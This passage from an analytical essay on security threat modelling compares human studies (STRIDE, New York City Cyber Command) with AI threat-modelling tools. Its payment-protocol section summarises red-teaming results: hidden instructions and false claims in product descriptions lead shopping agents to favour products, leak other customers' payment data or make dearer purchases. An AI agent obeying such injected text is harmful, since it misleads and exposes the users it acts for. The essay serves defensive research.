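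Murray and colleagues accept much of the objection. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present and suggest relying on comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. They defend publishing numbers because it lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". This is a good reply to anyone who prefers verbal ratings, because a rating of "high" rests on the same guesses, and two people can agree on it while one has ten gangs in mind and the other has forty. The doubtful 40% in the count of gangs is easy to find and challenge because the researchers wrote it down. The reply supports publishing the working, but it gives a regulator no reason to treat the total as a pass-or-fail limit for models.

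The figures are also weakest for the catastrophes the code mainly addresses. An expected loss of $4 million a year could mean two ordinary attacks every year or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $4 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find rare extremes hard to judge, and suggest modelling them separately. Their estimates also cover only financial losses, although an attack on a hospital or a water supply can kill people.

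New kinds of attack are even harder to model, because their baseline is zero and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. The researchers say that the risk of such attacks has to be estimated in absolute numbers, without historical data, and that their method can't handle a threat nobody has thought of. A risk model built in early 2026 from past incidents would probably have left out the attack on Hugging Face.

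## How many threats human analysts find

A threat that nobody lists gets no safeguard, no test and no place in a risk model. Researchers have therefore measured how many threats people find when they analyse ordinary software, mostly using students. They report two figures. Precision is the share of the listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of the real threats that made it onto the list:

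precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

recall = correct / (correct + missed)

A team can get perfect precision by listing one obvious threat, and high recall by listing everything it can think of, so the two figures have to be read together.

### Ten teams and a newspaper publisher

Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 final-year master's students in computer science, from three years of the same course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams used STRIDE on a system for writing, selling and delivering digital newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's catalogue of typical threats. Each team could analyse the whole system or one part of it, such as the part that readers and advertisers use.

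Two security experts marked the results. On average, a team listed 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and missed 38.7. The average precision was 0.81 and the average recall 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or about half that counting the time spent writing them up.

| Team | Elements in diagram | Correct | Missed | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
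| 6 | 10 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 7 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Average of all ten | 14.3 | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Team 9 missed only 2 threats but listed 15 wrong ones, more than any other team, while team 8 missed 44 and listed one wrong one. Most companies should prefer team 9's list, because it has 37 more real threats and only 14 more wrong entries to dismiss. Team 9 also had the smallest diagram, which may have left it time to work through the whole catalogue. Across the ten teams, though, the number of correct threats wasn't linked to diagram size or hours spent.

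The students found STRIDE fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more threats. Every threat was found by at least one team. To the experts, the teams seemed overwhelmed by the number of questions in the catalogue, which has 20 for denial of service alone. In that category, the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found.

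In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large and they spent about three times as long, but their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and only one expert marked their work.

The third year also gave some evidence that an incomplete list is useful. Before using STRIDE, the teams had to write down what the system needed for secure logins, and all four assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted connections and sessions that expire. Scandariato and colleagues present this as a preliminary observation, because there were few teams and the conditions were loosely controlled.

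### What the experts counted as missed

The experts went through Microsoft's catalogue and decided which of its threats could apply to the publishing system. A threat counted as missed if it applied and the team's report contained no example of it. One example was enough, even if the threat could occur in many places. Counting every place would have given an average of 214 possible threats per team.

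For seven of the ten teams, the correct and missed threats add up to 60, whichever part of the system they analysed. Recall in this study is therefore the share of about 60 catalogue entries that a team used. The students had the catalogue in front of them, so their low recall was due more to a lack of thoroughness than of imagination.

The study can't show how many threats the catalogue left out. Suppose the system faced 100 kinds of threat and the catalogue covered 60 of them. A team that found 21 of the 60, and none of the other 40, would have a measured recall of 35% but a true recall of 21%. If a team had thought of one of the other 40, the experts would have marked it wrong, because a threat had to match a catalogue entry to count as correct, and the team's precision would have fallen.

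No one attacked the system to check the answers. A "correct" threat is a potential vulnerability that two experts considered realistic, based on the documentation and the team's description.

### Two versions of STRIDE

The usual version of STRIDE checks each element of the diagram separately. Another version checks interactions, such as a sensor sending a reading to a control box. Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared the two versions in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, in which 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system.

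| Study | Version | Correct threats per team | Correct threats per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | By element | 14.3 | 4.35 | 0.62 |
| 2018 | By interaction | 11.6 | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| 2022 | By element | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 2022 | By interaction | 5.9 | 3.57 | 0.43 |

Checking by element did slightly better than checking by interaction in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022, but neither study found a significant difference in precision or speed. The 2018 study did find a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equally good, but their data were inconclusive. On this evidence, a team has little reason to prefer either version, although the students who checked by interaction liked their version more.

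Precision was about half as high in the replication as in the newspaper study, partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted an entry as wrong if it lacked a description or an assumption, even when it named the right element and the right kind of threat. One pair listed 70 threats and got 63 wrong, almost half of all the wrong entries from the 12 teams that checked by element. The pairs also worked for only about two hours, while the newspaper teams put in an average of 25 hours of work between them. Precision figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

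### Ranking the risks first

Experts may do better than students and may also know which threats to ignore. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven people from the automotive industry, nearly all experienced in threat analysis. Split into two teams, they had six hours to analyse an app that lets a driver or technician update a vehicle's software. The team of three used STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. The team of four used a variant called eSTRIDE, in which analysts first decide which assets matter most, then follow those assets through the diagram and skip threats that don't endanger them.

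| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Entries too vague to judge | 15 | 0 | |

The eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found. The STRIDE team had considered some of the same places but moved on, in one case noting that "Repudiation is not a problem." Some of its entries were vague, such as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat by stating what data an attacker could collect and what they could do with it, which is specific enough for a developer to act on, unlike the STRIDE team's entry.

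Neither team listed anything the researchers judged wrong, so both had a precision of 1 if the vague entries are left out. Counting the vague entries as wrong would cut the STRIDE team's precision to 12/27, or 0.44.

Tuma and colleagues didn't measure recall, but the overlap allows a rough estimate with a method that biologists use to count fish. Six of the eSTRIDE team's 13 threats were also on the STRIDE team's list. If the teams searched independently and all threats were equally easy to find, the STRIDE team found about 6/13 of everything there was to find, which gives a total of

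12 × 13 / 6 = 26

The two teams of experts found 19 threats together, and on this estimate each team found about half of all the threats. Neither assumption really holds. Both teams tend to find the obvious threats, which makes the estimate too low, while teams that deliberately search in different ways overlap less, which makes it too high. Whatever the true total, the second team added seven correct threats to the first team's 12.

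Only one team used each method, so the difference may have come from the people. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee. One member of the STRIDE team arrived half an hour late, and the team finished an hour early. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to two industrial case studies and again reported that the two methods yielded a similar number of threats in the time available, but that eSTRIDE yielded twice as many high-priority ones.

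If a team starts by ranking what is important and gets it wrong, as it easily could with Anthropic's hacking exercises, it never examines what it ranked low. A count of threats doesn't show this problem.

### What happened in New York

None of these studies followed a list of threats to see whether it prevented anything. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues did so in *The Battle for New York*, a 2017 study at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. They taught 25 employees a method called Center of Gravity, adapted from military strategy. The analyst identifies the one asset on which everything else depends, works out what it needs, and lists what could take those things away.

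After an hour's class, each employee applied the method to their own job, which took about 37 minutes on average. They proposed 147 safeguards. They said 33% of these were new and another 31% improved on existing ones. Two of the organisation's leaders thought 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, but only 16 were detailed enough to put into practice. A month later, 20 employees still used ideas from the training in their daily work.

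Stevens and colleagues then followed three of the adopted recommendations for 120 days.

| Recommendation | What the city did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require a second proof of identity at login | Tried it on 80 accounts | It stopped attempts to take over five accounts with special privileges |
| Watch machines nobody was monitoring | Installed 1,331 sensors | Staff detected and dealt with 541 intrusion attempts |
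| Pay outsiders to look for flaws | Ran a 24-hour trial with 17 researchers | They found three unknown flaws in a public web server |

These are real benefits for about two hours of training per person. The 541 attempts are the least informative result, because sensors on almost any unmonitored machines would probably have recorded some, so the number reflects the machines' exposure rather than the quality of the analysis. There was also no comparison group, so the city might have adopted some of these measures anyway, especially since a second login step is standard advice. Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed the relevant security standards and still hadn't taken these steps, which is a fair point in favour of the training.

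Nobody counted the threats that the employees missed. Two employees had reasoned that automated scanners overlook complicated flaws, and one of them recommended a bug bounty. Their analysis identified a weakness in how the city looked for flaws, but people found the web server flaws only by attacking the server.

### A payment protocol on paper and under attack

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) allows a closer comparison between analysing an AI system and attacking it. Google introduced it in 2025 so that AI agents can shop and pay on a person's behalf. Digitally signed documents called mandates record what the user authorised, and the shop and the payment companies check them before any money moves. The signatures prove that nobody altered the purchase after signing, but they can't prove that the agent chose what the user wanted, because the agent reads merchants' product descriptions before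 anyone signs.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed the design of version 0.2. They divided a purchase into five phases, considered five ways of deploying the protocol, and listed 48 threats. They rated eight of these high risk in at least one kind of deployment. Eight other raters then scored a sample of the threats by the same rules, and their scores matched the original risk band in 111 of 120 cases. They agreed with the original ratings much more closely than the two automotive teams agreed with each other, but they were scoring threats that somebody else had already found.

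Two red-teaming studies attacked shopping agents that use the protocol. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an agent and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. When they acted as a malicious user, the agent exposed another user's data in two of ten trials. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) attacked Google's sample code through product descriptions. Instructions to fetch another customer's payment details worked in 90% of trials, and instructions to corrupt the shopping cart worked in 56%. When the descriptions gave no instructions but falsely claimed, for example, that the cheaper product had been discontinued, the agent chose the more expensive one in 73.3% of trials.

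Here is how far these results match the 48 threats. The matching is approximate, because neither red team used the list.

| What the attackers achieved | Closest entry in the design analysis | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions put a product first | Hostile text reaches the agent before signing | Clear |
| Hidden instructions corrupt the cart | The same entry | Clear |
| A false claim leads to a dearer purchase | The same entry | Clear, though the entry is broader |
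| A merchant's text makes the agent fetch another customer's payment details | The same entry covers the route, but not this result | Partial |
| A malicious user obtains another user's data | A shared payment service mixes up data belonging to different merchants | None |

The clear matches are weaker evidence than they look. Aviv and colleagues cite the study by Debi and colleagues, so they already knew that hostile product descriptions work, and Louck and colleagues built on the same study. The matches therefore don't show how many of the attacks the design analysis would have predicted by itself. The last row is more surprising, because Aviv and colleagues mention that attack in their review of earlier work, but none of their 48 entries describes it exactly.

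The list doesn't show how vulnerability differs between models, and it treats an instruction and a false claim as the same threat. When Louck and colleagues tested the attacks, the false claim worked on all 17 Google models they tried, including some that resisted the instructions. It worked on one model from another company only 1.2% of the time. The false claim is a sentence about stock, so a model trained to distrust commands in a product description has no command to distrust. The testers had refined their wording against the undefended agent, so the high success rates apply to a practised attacker.

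The red teams did not test most of the threats on the list, so their results don't show whether those threats are real. Some would be hard to demonstrate in a brief attack on a shopping agent. For example, a marketplace may hide which seller supplied the goods, a data-deletion rule may lead to the loss of evidence needed in a dispute, and old signatures may become forgeable while companies still rely on them. The list also includes the reuse of a valid mandate, for which *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes a defence.

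Aviv and colleagues tested their eight high-risk threats in five demonstrations. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A change to the agent's prompt has weakened the check on spending limits. The merchant claims that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80 and returns a quote that omits the payee. The user approves the broader permission, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. The attack requires three separate entries on the list to occur together, so it would have failed in a test of any one alone. No complete public deployment of the protocol existed, so the researchers built their own, and a real one may have safeguards that theirs lacked.

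Louck and colleagues found another problem by reading the sample code. Google accepts in its security document that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates, such as a maximum price, to contain the damage. The sample agent for purchases that the user confirms in person leaves those limits empty. An analyst who read only the specification would have seen the limits and might have counted them as a safeguard.

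### Three kinds of check on the same flaws

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for their threats by reading the source code and settings, comparing the rules that different parts of the system follow, and running prepared attacks on a copy. They tried it on 18 flaws in their own test system, running each kind of check five times.

| Which checks found the flaw | Number of flaws |
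|---|---|
| Only reading the code and settings | 3 |
| Only comparing the parts' rules | 3 |
| Only attacking | 1 |
| More than one kind of check, in at least some runs | 7 |
| None | 4 |

The three kinds of check together found 14 of the 18 flaws, or 78%. No kind made another unnecessary, so analysis on paper and attacks found different things here. The one flaw that only the attacks found, the agent calling tools too early or in the wrong order, depends on what the agent does when it runs.

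The attacks did worst overall, but this is a poor measure of red teaming because the scanner had prepared attacks for only some of the threats and didn't adapt them as a person would. The prepared attacks never detected hostile text reaching the agent, although three of the test deployments had this flaw. Debi and colleagues exploited the same weakness in ten trials out of ten. The researchers wrote the list and the scanner themselves, so 78% is probably optimistic for somebody else's system. They don't report how many false alarms the scanner raised.

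### From newspapers and cars to AI systems

The students, the automotive experts and the city employees all analysed systems that contained no language model. Some of their problems have little to do with the technology. People skip questions when there are too many, they overestimate how complete their work is, and two capable teams produce different lists. There is no obvious reason why these problems would go away if the system included a language model. In the drone wargame, the defenders' recall was 48%, close to the students' range, although it was measured against an opponent's list instead of a catalogue.

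In both comparisons of the STRIDE versions, students listed few threats under elevation of privilege, the category that revealed prompt injection in the email assistant. STRIDE applies this category only to processes, so there were fewer such threats to list. But rushing through it could matter more for AI, because an analyst may then miss an agent's most important weakness.

The recall figures don't transfer to AI systems, because they depend on a fairly stable catalogue. Suppose every technique in MITRE's ATLAS applied to a product, and an analyst had listed 33 of them just before the catalogue grew from 66 to 84. The analyst's recall would have fallen from 50% to 39% without any change to the product or the list. The 1999 categories still help sort the new techniques, but students who missed two-thirds of the threats in a finished catalogue would probably do no better with one that is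 still growing.

Precision poses a different problem, because experts can't always tell from an AI system's design whether a listed threat is real. In ordinary software, they can often judge a threat by checking whether the design includes a particular safeguard. But a false claim in a product description misleads a shopping agent only some of the time, and how often depends on the model. When Louck and colleagues moved from one of Google's small models to its successor, the false claim's success rate rose from 23.3% to 73.3%. The diagram was the same for both models, so an expert judging that threat would have had to run the attack on each.

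## AI models that write threat models

Threat modelling by hand is slow, but a language model can write a threat model of a whole application in minutes. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services in which a series of AI agents reads an application's source code and writes attack trees for it.

### From source code to attack trees

The first agent reads the code and configuration files and summarises which cloud services the application uses, how people log in and where the data goes. A second agent uses this summary to write threats. Each threat is one sentence that names an attacker, their access, what they do and the result. One threat to a chatbot was that an insider with permission to read the database of past conversations could obtain personal data that the chatbot's filters had failed to remove.

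Other agents then build the attack trees in parallel, one for each threat. In the chatbot's tree, the insider lists the database's tables, scans the one with the conversations, extracts the personal data and copies it elsewhere. Working this way is fast, but the agents can't see each other's trees, so if one stolen account makes two harms possible, ThreatForest models the theft twice.

The next stage matches each step of a tree to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If **s** is the list for an attack step and **t** the list for a technique, then

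similarity = (**s** · **t**) / (|**s**| × |**t**|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. ThreatForest picks the technique with the highest similarity, as long as it reaches 0.3. For scanning the conversations it picked "Chat Messages", which is reasonable. For the insider's existing permission it picked "Serverless Execution", a way of running programs, although holding a permission isn't an action at all. A last agent writes a safeguard for each technique, such as limiting each part of the program to specific tables.

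After each stage, ordinary code checks the output and sends faulty work back. The code can catch a threat to a component that doesn't exist, but not a threat that is plausible but wrong. To help catch those errors, ThreatForest can pause at three points so that a person can correct the summary, answer questions about the application and review the threats.

### Twelve threats for every application

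Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. For comparison, they asked the same model, with the same access to the code, for a complete threat model in a single request. In the scores below, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good, except for matching, where the score is the share of matches that the raters accepted.

| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single request |
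|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Score for threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Score for attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Score for matching to ATT&CK | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Score for safeguards | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The single request did better on three of the four scores. Leo and colleagues blame the embedding model for the poor matching and argue that the extra agents pay for themselves in breadth. Some of that breadth is worth little. If the single request matched every step, as ThreatForest nearly always did, the acceptable matches per application come to

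0.29 × 240 ≈ 70 for ThreatForest

0.63 × 87 ≈ 55 for the single request

ThreatForest therefore produced about 15 more acceptable matches, but also about 170 bad ones instead of 32. The bad matches occur partly because ATT&CK has no entry for some attacks on cloud services, and the minimum similarity of 0.3 almost never stops the system from choosing an entry anyway.

The system also listed exactly 12 threats for every application, from a car factory to a travel site. That number, like the 31 checks for the email assistant, probably reflects the tool more than the danger. The system produced only nine trees for the chatbot's 12 threats, and the paper doesn't explain why.

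Leo and colleagues compare generating a threat model with AI, which took ten minutes and cost under $8, with several days of work by hand. Somebody still has to read the result, which takes four hours at one minute for each of about 240 safeguards.

### When the judge has the same blind spots

Three language models graded everything ThreatForest wrote, and all three belong to the same model family as the one that wrote it. A model that wasn't trained on some kind of attack will leave it off the list, and a rater with the same gap won't mark it as missing. Suppose an application faces 20 real threats and this family of models can identify only 12 of them. A list of those 12 could get full marks for completeness even though its recall is only 60%.

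As a precaution, Leo and colleagues told one AI rater to be generally critical, another to penalise anything that didn't fit the application, and a third to look for omissions and inventions. A fourth AI then reviewed the grades and could only confirm or lower them, citing a specific defect whenever it lowered one. The raters mostly agreed, but they would also agree if they all missed the same flaws.

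The most useful precaution was to have a model from a different family grade 56 of the items without seeing the first grades. Its grades were within one level of the panel's in 97.6% of cases, but identical in only about half. "Within one level" is a lenient test on a five-level scale, since three of the five grades are within one level of "acceptable". The outside model usually graded more favourably, so the panel doesn't seem to have overrated ThreatForest's output. That is reassuring about the items on the list, but it is little evidence about what both model families would overlook.

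The researchers acknowledge this remaining risk and rely on human experts to catch it, but the experts' review wasn't a condition for publishing the scores. Leo and colleagues have also trained a model on the panel's verdicts to pick out good matches. In a first trial it did much better than an untrained version, though it will also have learned the panel's mistakes.

*New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024) reports a pilot in which ChatGPT judged bogus threats realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. Models have improved a great deal since then.

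### Scoring against known flaws

Researchers can avoid AI judges by using an application whose flaws are already known. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two practice applications deliberately filled with flaws. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's older tool, which applies STRIDE by fixed rules. A human expert decided whether each flaw matched a listed threat.

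ThreMoLIA found 65 of the 70 flaws, and Microsoft's tool found 39. ThreMoLIA's best runs found all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool found none of them. The total of 65 slightly overstates ThreMoLIA's performance because it combines two runs for the bank. Separately, those runs found 54 and 52 of the bank's 63 flaws, and together they found 58.

This recall is much higher than the students', but Adamov and colleagues didn't count false alarms. Applications built for teaching contain mostly well-known flaws, so a long list of such flaws would score well. GPT-5 may also have seen these applications in training, which is why the researchers renamed them.

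The results were worse when people wrote the answer key. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists by novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts find. The two studies suggest that these tools are good at finding common flaws and weaker where a human expert would be most useful. But the 2025 study matched the lists with embedding models, which did very badly in ThreatForest, so some of the shortfall may come from the matching. The tools also predate the current models.

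### ASTRIDE reads the diagram

ThreatForest needs source code, so it can't help a team that has only a diagram of its system. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) works from such a diagram. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE, the A, for attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection, false content planted in an agent's memory, and unsafe use of tools. Three models that can interpret images each examine the diagram, and OpenAI's gpt-oss combines their answers into one threat model.

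The extra category is a sensible addition to the checklist, because prompt injection is easy to miss under "elevation of privilege". The evidence for the automated part is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 diagrams that a program had generated along with their threats, so the models learned to reproduce that program's answers. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training but afterwards also found false content in memory and unsafe tool use.

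Bandara and colleagues conclude that the system significantly improves accuracy, but they report no precision or recall. The system produced a longer list in a few examples, but this doesn't show that the new entries are right or that few are missing. They also found signs of overfitting, where a model partly memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones.

Like a human analyst working from a diagram, ASTRIDE can't examine a connection that the diagram omits. ThreatForest reads configuration files, so it might detect a connection that the designers never drew.

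### Students with a chatbot's advice

In most of these systems, a person is supposed to check the list, so it matters how well people can spot bogus threats and recognise real ones. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a planned experiment and a pilot. In the pilot, 41 master's students judged ten real and ten bogus threats. Each student had a data-flow diagram, access to ChatGPT, both or neither.

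| Help | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The students with ChatGPT alone recognised more real threats than those with no help, but they also accepted more bogus ones, so their total was hardly better. The students with both kinds of help did little better than guessing. The groups were small, and the chatbot was GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. Every student with access to ChatGPT took the first advice it gave, and this may also happen with newer tools.

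The slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025) summarise the finished experiment under the title "Less is more". They report no benefit from some help over none, or from more help over some. The slides give no figures, so it is hard to judge how large a benefit the experiment could have missed. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a related study of 98 students, found that data-flow diagrams made no significant difference when students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between the parts. These experiments didn't test whether diagrams help people find threats, so they may still do so.

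*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) studied people doing security tasks with a language model. The participants did better overall with the model, and those who started with it also did better on later tasks without it. But some gave up a correct answer when the model confidently gave a wrong one, and others ignored good advice because it sounded hesitant.

People's opinions of these tools are a poor guide to accuracy. The security experts who reviewed the output of *Auspex* (2025), another AI tool for threat modelling, mostly agreed that it improved the experience. In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, 14 of the 21 students who had ChatGPT called it useful for one of the two scenarios.

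### Aardvark and Codex Security

In October 2025, OpenAI began a private trial of Aardvark, a tool that tests whether the flaws it finds are real, which leaves less for a person to judge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the tool first reads a whole codebase and writes a threat model describing what the software is supposed to protect and how. It then checks the existing code and each new change against the threat model to find flaws. When it finds a likely flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox and proposes a repair for a person to review.

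In March 2026 OpenAI released the tool more widely as Codex Security. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation, it tests the most promising suspected vulnerabilities before showing them to the user. OpenAI says the reviewer receives a record of each test as evidence, including the program's output and any errors. It also says the tool complements conventional code scanners and doesn't replace them.

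ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026) reports that Codex Security found 792 critical vulnerabilities in 1.2 million commits, or about one per 1,500 commits. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* adds that the false positive rate fell by more than half during the trial, that findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%, and that in one case noise fell by 84% from its initial level.

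These figures show how much the tool improved, but not how good it is. A false-positive rate that fell from 80% to 38% and one that fell from 10% to 4% would both fit OpenAI's statement, but they would mean very different things to a developer. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a test of the tool. The figures also don't show what the threat model contributes, because that would require comparing the tool's results with and without one.

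### Whether unproven weaknesses are still worth listing

If an AI can build and test an exploit cheaply, a team might skip the list and fix whatever the AI manages to break. The case for doing so is mostly about the reader's time. Somebody who can get a list for $1.33 will soon have more entries than anyone can check. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, measured this with CREED, a tool that lists potential flaws in code without testing them. It correctly explained 39 of 50 known vulnerabilities, more than any competing tool, and produced 7.9 reports for each one:

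39 × 7.9 ≈ 308 reports

Some of the other 269 or so may describe real flaws, but a developer would have to read them to find out. OpenClaw's maintainers have had to read through hundreds of invalid reports in the same way.

AI-written entries can also be too general to act on. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues found that one tool listed the advice "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat. They want each entry to include a flaw specific to the design, the reason it matters and a remedy. A working exploit provides much of this and proves that the flaw is real.

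Developers may therefore tend to fix confirmed flaws and ignore long lists, but the 2026 studies don't measure whether they do. ThreatForest ran on sample applications, and CREED's benchmark contained only flaws that developers had already fixed. In the New York study, the city implemented several recommendations before anyone had demonstrated an attack.

A tester also needs to know what counts as a failure. One of Liu and Böhme's examples is a function that checks whether a user belongs to the right website before cancelling a payment, but doesn't check whether the payment is theirs. In a test, the program cancels someone else's payment without any error, which is a flaw only if customers aren't allowed to cancel each other's payments. CREED worked out that rule by itself because it is standard practice. A rule specific to one organisation, such as who may learn about a medical appointment,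 is harder to infer from code, and somebody has to write it down. OpenAI's own tool writes a threat model before it starts looking for flaws, so its exploits also depend on a kind of list.

Exploits also need a system to run against, so Codex Security can't test one that exists only as a drawing, which is when a dangerous connection is easiest to remove. Researchers know less about how well AI does at this stage. *ACSE-Eval* (2025) points out that existing security tests for language models focus on building exploits and neglect reasoning about a system's architecture.

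Some suspected flaws are too dangerous to test by exploiting them. A hospital can't let an AI attack the machines that keep patients alive, and a copy of the system may differ from the original in a way that affects the result. Testing exploits in a sandbox is also risky, as OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face. Checking one suspected flaw is a much narrower task, but it relies on the same kind of isolation.

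The best use of cheap exploits is to sort the list. Suppose a team has 100 entries, of which 20 are real, and an AI confirms 12 of those. The team fixes the 12 first. Among the other 88 entries, 8 are still real:

8 / 88 ≈ 9%

Of the 88 entries that the tests did not confirm, one in eleven is a real flaw, compared with one in five on the full list before testing, so the team can reasonably spend less time on each. Deleting all 88 would discard eight real flaws, perhaps including those too dangerous to test. The team should check the most harmful entries by hand and record why each test failed. Because exploits now take little effort to produce, the team can also repeat the tests whenever a setting or a model changes.
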